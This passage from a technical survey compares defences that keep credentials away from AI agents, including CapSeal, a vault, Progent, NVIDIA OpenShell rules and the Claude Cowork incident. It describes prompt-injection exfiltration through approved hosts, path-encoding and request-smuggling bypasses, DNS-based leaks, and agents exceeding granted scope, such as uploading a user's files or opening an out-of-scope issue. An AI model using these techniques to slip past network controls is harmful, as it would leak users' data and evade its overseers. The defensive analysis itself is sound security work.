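Jin and colleagues wrote three scenarios for HTTP and three for SSH:

- In the benign scenarios, the agent made an approved web request or ran an approved read-only command.
- In the leakage scenarios, a prompt tried to make the agent reveal the API key or the SSH credential.
- In the out-of-scope scenarios, a prompt called for an authenticated request to the wrong host or path, or for an SSH command outside the grant.

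Scripts drove the runs with fixed prompts and targets. The comparison systems, B1 and B2, were "direct-secret baselines", but the paper doesn't explain how they differed.

| Share of trials | Protocol | B1 | B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key leaked | HTTP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key leaked | SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Out-of-scope use succeeded | HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Out-of-scope use succeeded | SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
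| Benign request completed | HTTP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Benign request completed | SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The systems differed only in HTTP key leakage. Both baselines exposed the API key in every trial, while CapSeal never did, as expected from its design.

The SSH leakage test couldn't show an improvement because the baselines didn't leak either. Jin and colleagues counted a leak only when credential material appeared in output the agent could see. An SSH client uses a private key without printing it, so the key may never have appeared in that output.

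The out-of-scope test has the same problem. No system made a successful out-of-scope request, so the result does not show that CapSeal's constraints reduced misuse. Something else stopped the baselines. For example, the script may never have sent the harmful request, or the target may have refused it.

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for out-of-scope use runs from 0 to 0.037. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but with no events in n trials, the interval's upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which gives 0.037 when n is about 100. These trials all repeat the same scripted scenario, so the interval is very weak evidence about a different attack.

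The benign results give little evidence of how much legitimate work the restrictions prevent. Each protocol had one benign scenario, and it used an action that the grant already allowed. A fairer test would include legitimate tasks that a strict broker is likely to block, such as uploading a file or investigating an unfamiliar fault.

### The time CapSeal adds

Jin and colleagues also timed 500 requests per system and protocol.

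| System | HTTP median | HTTP 95th percentile | SSH median | SSH 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.160 ms | 0.201 ms | 7.470 ms | 9.954 ms |
| CapSeal | 0.309 ms | 0.351 ms | 7.678 ms | 10.500 ms |
| S1 | 0.392 ms | 0.457 ms | 7.795 ms | 9.871 ms |
| S2 | 0.896 ms | 1.026 ms | 8.421 ms | 10.442 ms |

CapSeal added 0.149 ms to the median HTTP request and 0.208 ms to the median SSH command. Both delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to choose its next action.

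These figures exclude the time the model takes to run and, since the targets were local, any delay from a real network. The SSH figures also exclude key exchange and login, because the test reused an open connection. A broker or direct client that opened a new connection for each command would take longer.

S1 and S2 are simplified reconstructions of two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper, without their model calls. Jin and colleagues conclude that CapSeal was the fastest of the three systems that check requests. Its median latencies were the lowest of the three, but it had the highest 95th-percentile latency for SSH. S1's 95th percentile for SSH was lower than even the direct connection's, so random variation probably explains much of the difference.

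### How Corvic adds a key

Corvic stores each integration as a connector, which contains the address of an API, the secret and the name of the header that should carry it. The agent's code receives only an identifier for the connector and makes an ordinary request without the secret. If the request is for the connector's host, the vault adds the secret outside the agent's sandbox. A request to any other host goes out without it.

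This host-bound injection makes it hard for the agent to send the key to an attacker's server. Kenney and colleagues do not claim to have verified any rules finer than the host restriction, so the agent may still be able to do everything the key permits at the approved host.

### Sixteen probes

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault on 27 September 2026 from inside its Python sandbox. They ran one experiment with a GitHub connector and another with a connector for FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 security results matched.

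| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub's user endpoint without supplying a key | The call succeeded |
| Inspect that request before it leaves the sandbox | No authorization header |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 common credential paths | No key found |
| Send requests to three echo services, which return what they receive | No key in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API, which had no connector | Refused for lack of authentication |
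| Ask two cloud metadata services for a machine credential | Both requests timed out |

The successful GitHub call was the positive control. Without it, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed every test for leaks. The requests to the echo services and OpenAI's API were negative controls, used to check that the vault did not attach the key to requests for other hosts.

The echo services were not approved hosts, so there was no reason for the vault to send them a key. The probes therefore don't show whether the vault would remove a key that an approved host returned in its response. Kenney and colleagues also did not test a compromised approved host or a chain of redirects. A redirect tells the client to repeat its request at another address, and a poorly written client might send the key there too.

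The experiments included no repeated trials and did not check how the vault encrypts keys, separates customers or keeps its audit log. All the requests to outside services only read data, and the experiments did not expose an agent to prompt injection. They were a useful check of where the key goes but could not measure misuse.

### The failed FRED connector

The misconfigured connector mentioned earlier was the one for FRED. The vault put the key in a header instead of the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark), and FRED returned an error that the `api_key` variable was not set.

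Kenney and colleagues scored the connector's usefulness separately from its security, so this failure is not among the 16 results. Two connectors are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the one failure shows that a broker can block legitimate work that nobody meant to restrict.

The failure also makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence of security. FRED would have returned the same error if the vault had added no key, so the clean searches in that experiment don't show that the vault was protecting a key in use. Only the GitHub experiment had a successful authenticated call.

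A broker that supports query strings needs extra safeguards because programs often log complete web addresses. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing both query-string secrets and authorization headers from logs.

### Scores for the remaining threats

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
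|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Agent sends a credential to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector has too many privileges | 20 | 15 |

These scores are ratings by the vendor's staff, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that half as many prompt injections would succeed. The ordering is plausible, though, because hiding a key does not reduce what the key can do. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

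### Progent's rules for tool calls

Researchers have already run such benchmarks on systems that restrict tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a set of rules. A rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The system blocks any call that doesn't match a rule.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A separate logic program checks each change, and any change that would permit new calls needs approval. An email from a stranger could lead the model to propose a harmful rule, but the rule would not take effect without approval.

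The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. In these tests, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that tried to steer the agent toward a different hotel.

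They report that Progent largely preserved the agent's ability to do its tasks. Developers of competing systems later measured a larger drop in task completion. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) restored the two travel attacks and tested Progent on all 949 attack cases. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 73.61% of the user's tasks without a defence and 59.64% with Progent. The generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that Progent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In the same comparison, CaMeL, a stricter defence, stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 ordinary tasks.

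AgentDojo may also understate lost expressiveness. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and Progent was much less useful on them. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

Newer results are better. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own system checks whether sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source. With GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.23% to zero and barely affected task completion under attack. When there was no attack, however, the defence lowered task completion by 7.2 percentage points.

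### Adding one layer at a time

These comparisons measure whole systems, so they don't show which part prevents an attack. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) added controls in stages. Its main test used 2,000 synthetic requests: 1,093 attacks, 555 legitimate requests that the system should allow, and 352 requests that were not malicious but broke an access rule.

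They began with rules that limit each role to certain tools and data. Next they added a check that the request stays within one tenant, meaning one customer's data. They then added a policy layer with a risk score, and finally cryptographic checks of the request's credential and of the program that would carry it out. The table gives averages over ten sets of 2,000 requests.

| Controls | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
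|---|---|---|
| Role rules | 70.5% | 0% |
| Role rules and tenant check | 74.3% | 0% |
| Policy layer added | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Cryptographic checks added | 77.5% | 4.3% |

The simple tenant check blocked more additional attacks than the policy layer and refused no legitimate requests. A stricter risk threshold blocked 99.91% of attacks in the first set but also refused 89.91% of legitimate requests. At the normal threshold, 46.6% of the prompt injections in that set succeeded even with every control active, because they used permitted tools on permitted data.

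Ali and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's reference tool calls through a gateway with two rules. The destination of an action had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and high-risk actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks and allowed all the calls needed for 91 of 97 tasks.

Its errors resemble those of a strict broker. It let a phishing link go to a colleague because the colleague was in the directory. It refused five legitimate Slack invitations because the agent had found the new user's email address on a web page.

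The synthetic results depend heavily on how Ali and colleagues generated the requests, since they designed both the attacks and the policy. No live model took part in either test, so the figure of 91 tasks means that the gateway allowed the expected calls, not that an agent completed the work. Their design also assumes that the agent never has credentials, so the study can't show what hiding the key contributes.

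Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, shows why each control needs its own comparison. Jing's system accepts typed requests and binds each approval to the exact bytes that will run. Attack success was 98.3% with direct execution, 30.8% with the system but without the operating system's sandbox, and 7.7% with the full system, which also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Anyone who compared only direct execution with the full system would have attributed the sandbox's effect to the approval system.

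### A test to separate custody from constraints

A better test of CapSeal would vary key custody and request constraints independently, giving four versions to compare. All four would use the same executor, a program that sends the agent's HTTP requests and runs its SSH commands. The network would block every other route from the agent's machine to the target services.

The first variable is whether the agent's environment also contains a copy of the key. The second is whether the executor enforces schemas and command templates or, like Corvic, checks only the destination.

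| | Executor checks only the destination | Executor also checks the request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has a copy of the key | Key can leak; agent can misuse it freely at the service | Key can leak; checks limit the agent's misuse |
| Only the executor has the key | Key stays hidden; agent can misuse it freely at the service | Key stays hidden; checks limit the agent's misuse |

These are the expected results if each mechanism works. A fifth version would represent the usual setup without a broker, in which the agent has the key and can contact the services directly.

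*PACE* (2026) provides a precedent for testing every combination of controls. It did so with three controls on 1,167 cases. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time with no controls, and two of the controls each reduced this to zero alone. Adding those two one after the other would have attributed the entire reduction to whichever came first.

The test would need three outcomes.

The disclosure test would use a new synthetic key in each run. *CredLeakBench* (2026) identifies leaks from a log of network traffic rather than from the agent's own account. The test could do the same and also search the agent's output for encoded copies of the key. A tester would then try any leaked key from another machine.

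Misuse would appear in the service's own records of what the agent changed or read. The test should separate actions outside the grant, such as deleting a storage volume, from harmful actions within it, such as paying a forged invoice from an approved supplier. The request checks should stop the first kind but may allow the second.

To measure how much useful work the agent can do, the researchers would give it tasks, half of them routine and half requiring something the operator had not foreseen. One team would write the schemas and templates using the API documentation and the routine tasks. Another team would write the attacks and the unforeseen tasks without seeing the schemas or templates. The researchers would judge each task by its final result and count the legitimate requests that the executor refused.

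A pilot should first confirm that the attacks work when the agent has the key and the executor checks only the destination. Otherwise, the test could repeat CapSeal's result, in which the baselines had no SSH leaks or misuse for CapSeal to prevent.

Part of the test could use paired replay, which means sending the same request through several sets of controls from the same starting state. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) used this method with five small models and 128 attack scenarios. After reading planted text, the models chose 2,054 actions outside their task. A broad credential allowed 1,649 of them to succeed, while credentials limited to the task's actions and resources allowed none. The limited credentials also blocked no permitted requests, although the researcher supplied the correct limits in advance.

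Paired replay would precisely measure the effect of the request checks but not the effect of custody, because an agent that can see a key may decide to send it somewhere. To measure custody, the researchers would have to run the agent again in each version. They would also need live runs to learn what the agent does after a refusal, and whether an attacker who rewrites the planted text can get past the checks. The attacks should include repeated valid actions, because in an earlier pilot Hagverdiyev saw an agent make a duplicate payment that the limits on actions and resources allowed.

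The number of different scenarios matters more than the number of repetitions. If misuse occurred in 30% of scenarios without request checks, the researchers would need about 120 independent scenarios per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 15%.

Let m be the share of scenarios in which the agent misuses the service through the executor. With the key hidden, the effect of the request checks is:

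m(destination check only) − m(full checks)

With only the destination check, the effect of hiding the key is:

m(agent has a copy) − m(key hidden)

The second difference should be close to zero, because the agent can use the service equally well in both versions. Hiding the key should instead reduce its disclosure and later use from other machines. The difference in completed tasks between the two versions with a hidden key would measure how much the request checks reduce task completion. If the reduction were small for routine tasks but large for unforeseen ones, an operator could use strict checks for routine work and require a person's approval for the rest.

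## NVIDIA OpenShell: rules on method and path

OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA that runs agents in sandboxes, checks more of a request than Corvic's vault, which checks only where it goes, and less than CapSeal's broker, which checks the whole request against a schema. The agent writes its own web requests, and a proxy outside its control checks their method and path. The method gives the kind of action, such as GET to read or DELETE to delete, and the path usually identifies what to act on. NVIDIA has given the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which announced on 10 November that it had accepted OpenShell at its entry level (CNCF, 2026).

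### How a request leaves the sandbox

Each sandbox has a supervisor, a trusted process that starts before the agent and launches it with reduced rights. The agent's traffic has to go through the supervisor's proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, even a program that ignores its proxy settings can't avoid this, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. An HTTPS request normally goes through five steps:

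1. The proxy reads from the Linux kernel which program opened the connection. It refuses a program whose file has changed since its first use.
2. It looks for a policy entry that lists both the program and the destination. Without one, it refuses the connection.
3. It decrypts the traffic by presenting its own certificate in place of the service's. The supervisor has already configured the sandbox's programs to trust certificates of this kind.
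4. It compares the method, the path and, optionally, the query parameters with the entry's rules.
5. It runs any extra checks the operator has installed, adds the real credential and sends the request over a second encrypted connection.

The program check keeps a stray script from using an endpoint meant for one tool, but it does little against a hijacked agent that can run the approved tool. Approving an interpreter such as Python also approves any code the agent writes in it.

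### A policy for a documentation agent

Suppose an agent maintains the documentation in a GitHub repository called acme/website. This policy, which adapts a rule from NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, lets it read the repository but write only in the docs folder:

```yaml
network_policies:
  docs_agent:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
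        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/repos/acme/website/**"
          - allow:
              method: PUT
              path: "/repos/acme/website/contents/docs/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

GitHub's API uses PUT on these paths to create or replace a file. The proxy blocks PUT requests for `src/app.js` and DELETE requests for any file. The `enforcement` line is essential because NVIDIA's security guide from April 2026 lists `audit` as the default, in which the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request.

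The policy doesn't limit what the agent writes. Sphinx, a documentation tool, runs `docs/conf.py` as Python code when it builds the pages, so a hijacked agent could put malicious code in that file. The operator could prevent this by ending the second path in `*.md`, which permits only Markdown files. GitHub takes the branch name from the request body, so no path rule can confine the agent to a draft branch.

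Path patterns can match more than their author expects. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* now says that an asterisk can match across slashes, whereas the May 2026 version limited it to one part of a path. An example in the older version allows PATCH requests to `issues/*` in one repository so that an agent can edit issues. Under the current meaning, that rule also covers `issues/comments/55`, the path for editing a comment.

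### Placeholders instead of keys

The agent never receives the real key. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the sandbox's environment variables contain placeholders, such as `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN`. A program puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the token, and the proxy replaces it with the real key just before forwarding the request.

OpenShell can replace placeholders in headers, query parameters and paths, so it could supply a key to FRED, the data service that did not work with Corvic's vault. Replacement in request bodies is off by default. Some client libraries reject a key in the wrong format before sending a request, so OpenShell also recognises placeholders shaped like a provider's own tokens.

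The proxy inserts a key only if the network policy allows the request and the credential's own settings cover the host, port and path. If an operator mistakenly allows traffic to a file-sharing site, the proxy still does not send the GitHub token there.

The proxy doesn't rewrite responses, so if an approved service repeated the authorization header in an error message, the agent would probably see the real key. CapSeal tries to remove keys from responses.

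### What ordinary tools can still do

Existing programs work without changes because they read an ordinary environment variable and open an ordinary HTTPS connection. The agent can use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, or write a script with any library. With a request builder such as CapSeal, these programs can't use the credential unless someone adapts them to call the broker.

OpenShell also permits several things that CapSeal's schemas made difficult, including streamed answers from a chat service, binary file uploads, and Git over HTTPS. Git uses different paths for fetching and pushing. An operator can allow POST requests to `git-upload-pack`, the path for fetching, as an example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* does, and refuse `git-receive-pack`, the path for pushing. But a push carries its changes in the request body, so path rules can't restrict it to the docs folder.

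The policy above still blocks GitHub's links to later pages of a list of issues. Attaching a file to a release still requires a second host, and the built-in settings for the GitHub token cover only api.github.com and github.com, so the operator would need a custom credential profile as well as a new network rule.

The main limitation of these rules is that they don't control the request body. If the payment agent from the CapSeal example used OpenShell, a rule that allowed POST requests to the bank's payment path would permit any recipient and any amount. Similarly, rules for MCP can allow a tool by name but can't limit its arguments.

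An operator can install middleware, an extra module that inspects, rejects or replaces HTTP bodies, and could use it to apply a schema. The example module that comes with OpenShell only looks for strings that resemble API keys beginning with `sk-`, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it will find them all.

### GraphQL: reading and deleting on one path

In GraphQL, the query language introduced earlier, the path doesn't reveal the action. Railway, the hosting platform in the PocketOS incident, has a GraphQL API. An agent can send either of these operations as a POST request to `/graphql/v2`:

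```graphql
query { project(id: "p-17") { name } }

mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "v-204") }
```

A query reads data and a mutation changes it. A path rule that lets the agent send a query for a project's name also lets it send a mutation that deletes a storage volume.

OpenShell can parse the operation if the operator sets the endpoint's protocol to `graphql`. Rules can then refer to the operation's type, its name and its root fields, which are the outermost items it requests. In the examples above, the root fields are `project` and `volumeDelete`. These rules follow the approach that NVIDIA suggests for Railway:

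```yaml
rules:
  - allow:
      operation_type: query
  - allow:
      operation_type: mutation
      fields: [deploymentRestart]
deny_rules:
  - operation_type: mutation
    fields: ["*Delete", "*Destroy"]
```

An allow rule applies only if every root field matches it. A deny rule applies if any root field matches it, and it overrides the allow rules.

| Operation in the body | Result |
|---|---|
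| `query { project(id: "p-17") { name } }` | Allowed |
| `mutation { deploymentRestart(id: "d-3") }` | Allowed |
| `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "v-204") }` | Refused |
| `mutation { deploymentRestart(id: "d-3") volumeDelete(volumeId: "v-204") }` | Refused |

No allow rule covers deletion, so the deny rules are only a safeguard here. They would matter if someone later allowed all mutations, but they would still miss a new destructive operation whose name ended in, say, "Purge".

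The proxy refuses a whole batch of operations if it would refuse any one of them. It also refuses persisted queries, where the client sends only an identifier for a stored query, unless the operator has registered what the identifier means.

Operation names are a poor basis for a rule because the client chooses them. NVIDIA's reference includes an example rule that denies mutations whose names begin with `Admin`. A hijacked agent could send the same mutation under another name, so the operator should rely on root fields.

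The rules don't check arguments either. GitHub's REST API puts the repository's name in the path, but its GraphQL API takes it as an argument, so the documentation agent's policy has no exact equivalent in GraphQL rules. This is a practical problem because many `gh` commands use GraphQL. If the operator allows all queries to make those commands work, the agent can read every repository the token can reach. The same breadth of access led to the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

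NVIDIA's May 2026 example has a similar gap for write requests. Its REST rules let an agent create issues in only two repositories, but its GraphQL rules allow `createIssue` in any repository the token covers. A token limited to the right repositories would close both gaps.

### Connections without inspection

If an endpoint has no `protocol` setting, the proxy checks the host, port and program but applies no rules to the requests. NVIDIA's example for `pip`, which installs Python packages, works this way. The setting `protocol: tcp` does much the same for programs that don't use HTTP, such as database clients. A policy that lets a database client read a table also lets it delete the table, unless its database account lacks that permission.

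By default, OpenShell refuses to combine an uninspected endpoint with a stored credential. The operator can override this with the `allow_uninspected_credentials` setting. The proxy may then still insert the key if the traffic is HTTP, but it no longer limits what the agent does with the key at that host.

Private data can also leak through a connection that isn't inspected. NemoClaw, a related NVIDIA tool for running OpenClaw assistants, has a "Personal" setting that opens the two standard web ports to any requested host whose addresses are in its permitted ranges. NVIDIA notes that this rule doesn't inspect the protocol or the content. Restricting the agent to known hosts is safer, but data can still leak through an approved address, as happened with Claude Cowork.

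Wildcards add a less obvious way to leak data. If a policy allows TCP connections to `*.example.com`, a program can look up a name whose first part encodes stolen data. That part can have up to 63 characters, so each lookup can carry about 39 bytes at 5 bits per character. The data can reach the domain's name server even if the lookup fails and the program never opens a connection.

### When the proxy and the server disagree

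A well-written rule can still fail if the proxy and the service interpret the same request differently. Paths are one source of disagreement. In a web address, `%2F` is an encoded slash, and `..` refers to the parent folder. A hijacked agent might send a PUT request to this path:

```
/repos/acme/website/contents/docs/..%2Fsrc/app.js
```

Read literally, the path is inside the docs folder, but a server that decoded the slash and then resolved the `..` would write to `src/app.js`. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default, but an operator can permit them for services that need them, such as the npm registry. NVIDIA's example permits them on an endpoint that allows reads of any path and no writes, so an attacker gains little by disguising a path.

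Redirects are less of a problem because the agent's program has to send a new request to follow one, and the proxy checks that request like any other. If the program copies the authorization header into the new request, the header contains only a placeholder, and the proxy refuses the request if the credential's settings don't cover the new host.

The Host header names the site a request is for, which may differ from the address the client connected to. OpenShell compares the two, including the port, and rejects a mismatch. Two Host headers in one request can still cause confusion because programs may use different ones. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in libsoup, an HTTP library that used the last Host header, while proxies often use the first. GCVE also lists a September 2026 flaw in Netty, a networking library that accepted two conflicting host fields in one request.

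Conflicting lengths are more dangerous because they can hide a complete request. Klein (2020), in *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020*, dates this kind of attack to 2005. In this example, the Content-Length header, which gives the size of the body in bytes, appears twice:

```
PUT /repos/acme/website/contents/docs/a.md HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Content-Length: 61
Content-Length: 0

DELETE /repos/acme/website HTTP/1.1
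Host: api.github.com

```

If the proxy uses the first length and the server uses the second, the proxy treats the last three lines as the body of a permitted PUT request, while the server treats them as a new request to delete the repository. In March, latenighthackathon (2026) reported that OpenShell was vulnerable to this kind of conflict and proposed a change to reject such requests.

The hidden request would also need a credential. The proxy rejects a body that contains a placeholder unless the operator has turned on replacement in bodies. With replacement off, the DELETE request could reach GitHub only without a token, and GitHub would refuse it.

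Query parameters can repeat too. OpenShell requires every value of a repeated parameter to satisfy the rule, so it doesn't matter which value the service uses.

### Rules proposed by the agent

When a policy blocks useful work, OpenShell's policy advisor lets the agent ask for a new rule. This feature is off by default and works as follows:

1. After refusing an inspected request, the proxy returns an error that includes the host, program, method and path. It also directs the agent to a local address, `policy.local`.
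2. The agent can read the current policy there and submit a proposed rule with a reason.
3. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the rule. The developer can explain a rejection, for example by telling the agent to limit the rule to the docs folder, and the agent can then submit a narrower one.
4. An approved rule takes effect without a restart, and the agent tries the request again.

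This addresses a weakness of CapSeal's command templates, which leave an agent stuck when it meets a fault the operator didn't foresee. The developer can respond to needs as they arise instead of guessing them all in advance.

But a hijacked agent can also write proposals, and its reasons may be persuasive. NVIDIA advises developers to approve a proposal only if the rule itself matches the access they intend to grant. An attacker can also use the agent's view of the full policy to look for permitted actions that serve their purpose.

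Some proposals are necessarily too broad because the advisor accepts rules on method and path but not GraphQL rules. If the proxy refuses a `gh` command that uses GraphQL, the agent can propose allowing POST requests to `/graphql`, which would permit every query and mutation. The developer should reject this proposal and write the GraphQL rules by hand. OpenShell also drafts rules itself from summaries of refused connections. If it has no record of the methods and paths, it drafts a rule for an uninspected endpoint.

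Approvals that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the documentation agent asks to read a style guide in a private repository, and the developer agrees. A week later, the agent asks to open issues in a public repository to report a broken link, and the developer agrees again. Together, the two rules allow the agent to publish private material.

An agent that can read r private sources and write to w places that outsiders can see has r × w routes for a leak. With five private sources, each new public destination adds five routes, although the developer sees only one new rule.

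OpenShell prevents some accidental widening of access. Every program listed in a policy entry can reach every destination in that entry, so adding a program to an entry with three destinations grants three permissions. The gateway, which manages the policies, rejects such an update unless the update lists all three destinations.

NVIDIA also offers a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check a policy against a boundary the operator sets. According to NVIDIA, it can identify a specific action that exceeds the boundary. If the boundary allowed writes only to acme/website, the prover should flag the proposal to open issues elsewhere. It can't be expected to catch harm that depends on parts of a request the rules don't describe, such as the text of an issue.

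The Progent tests give some evidence that human review of new rules helps, but those tasks were short. NVIDIA's security guide warns that an approval permanently widens a running sandbox's policy, so a long-running agent may keep access it needed only once. An operator can avoid this by starting each task in a new sandbox and adding an approved rule to the initial policy only if later tasks need it.

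## Claude Cowork: files sent out through an approved address

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work that Anthropic released in January 2026. The user selects a folder, and the agent reads the files in it and runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described an attack that sent users' files out of the VM through an address on Cowork's list of approved hosts.

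### How the files left

Cowork kept the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the VM. A proxy let traffic out only to approved hosts, which included api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API. The attacker needed only a file with hidden instructions and an API key for their own Anthropic account:

1. The user puts the file in the folder, and the agent reads it.
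2. The agent follows the instructions and opens other files there.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use, and puts the attacker's key in the request.
4. The proxy recognises api.anthropic.com and lets the request through.
5. The attacker opens the files in their own account.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after Cowork's release. The planted file was a Word document with instructions in white, one-point type. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval. The same route worked in a second scenario with Claude Opus 4.5, a more resistant model.

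In October 2025, before Cowork existed, Johann Rehberger reported the flaw in the code-running feature of Anthropic's chat service. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, says that Claude often refused when the planted text contained a plain API key, but complied once he mixed in harmless code. One upload could carry 30 megabytes, about 20,000 times as much as the payment memo in the CapSeal example. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within an hour and reversed that decision five days later.

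### What an allowed host permits

Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows every function it offers. Anthropic's API answers model requests and also stores files for any customer with a valid key, so approving the host allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The key in the request determines which account receives the file. An upload with the user's own key would have used the same host, method, path and file, but the file would have gone to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

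The earlier formula for what an agent can do through a broker, P ∩ B, assumes a single key. If an attacker supplies a second key that permits the actions Pₐ, the agent can reach (P ∪ Pₐ) ∩ B. If the proxy checks only the host, B includes every action in Pₐ on that host, even when the user's key is hidden.

CapSeal's design blocks this attack by refusing authorization headers from the agent. Host-bound injection may not block it, because a broker that adds keys to some requests may still forward a request that already contains a key.

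### The repair and its location

Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM to intercept traffic to the Anthropic API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, because Cowork's list of approved hosts doesn't apply to fetches from Anthropic's network.

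Anthropic's servers couldn't make the token check by themselves, because the attacker's key was valid and a request from Cowork looked like one from any other program. The key was wrong only because of where the request came from. Inside the VM, the origin of a request is certain and only one token is legitimate.

A server can make a similar check if a trusted proxy identifies where the request came from. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a feature for business customers. The customer's proxy adds a header listing the organisations it permits, and Anthropic's servers refuse API keys from any others. This could stop an outside attacker's key but would still let through a malicious colleague's. Cowork's check is stricter because it accepts only one session's token.

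If the proxy is inside the VM, code that gains administrator rights there might be able to bypass it. A proxy on the host computer that handled only the VM's traffic could make the same check more safely.

The proxy also doesn't cover what Cowork does outside the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the software that runs the agent and fetches web pages now operates directly on the user's computer, under separate permission rules. Pluto Security's *Claude Cowork Security* reports that web search bypasses the network controls entirely.

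### Variants of the attack

An attacker might switch to another function of the same API and use the VM's own token. Anthropic's API has a web fetch tool, which retrieves a page for the model. Code in the VM could send a model request that turns on this tool and asks for a page on the attacker's website, with stolen data included in the address. Anthropic's servers would then deliver the data to the attacker by fetching the page.

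Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that the tool accepts only addresses that are already in the conversation and have at most 250 characters. Code that writes the whole request can meet the first condition by putting the address in the user's message. If 200 of the characters were Base64 text, each fetch could send out 150 bytes of a file.

Blocking headers might once have prevented this, because Anthropic's documentation in October 2025 showed a special header for turning on the tool. The 2026 examples turn it on in the request body, without that header. The session token may not permit the tool, and Anthropic doesn't say which headers its proxy blocks, so this route may already be closed. A body schema that excluded the tool would close it more reliably.

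An attacker would find it simpler to use another approved host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's API. Traffic to GitHub and two package registries stayed encrypted, so the proxy couldn't check whose credential it carried. If an agent pushed the user's files to GitHub with an attacker's token, the proxy could check only that the host was approved.

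Even a credential check at GitHub would leave a gap. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos describes finding one in Airut, a system that gives Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. Airut dropped unexpected credentials, and its token and path rules covered only selected repositories. In a scheduled security test, Claude still opened an issue in a public repository outside that selection. GitHub lets any authenticated user or app open issues in public repositories, and the request used GraphQL, so its path didn't identify the repository. Haulos fixed the problem by checking repository identifiers in the request body and adding a list of permitted operations.

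The table is based on the assumption that Cowork must be able to send model requests by POST. A rule that checks only the HTTP method couldn't distinguish these requests from file uploads, which also use POST.

| Attack | Method and path rule | Body schema or parser | Credential check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to Anthropic with the attacker's key | Stops it if Cowork needs no uploads | No, if uploads may contain any file | Stops it |
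| Model request with the attacker's key | No | No, because messages are free text | Stops it |
| Model request with the session token and web fetch | No | Stops it if the tool is excluded | No |
| Push to GitHub with the attacker's token | Stops it if the user needs no pushes | No, because a push contains packed files | Stops it if the proxy decrypts the traffic |
| Public GitHub issue through GraphQL with a valid token | No | Stops it if the parser checks the repository or operation | No |

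Checking both the credential and the body would stop all five, but the proxy would have to decrypt traffic to every approved host and have a record of which credential belongs there. The body check would also need separate rules for each service. Haulos warns that such code adds complexity and may contain exploitable bugs.

### The phishing exercise

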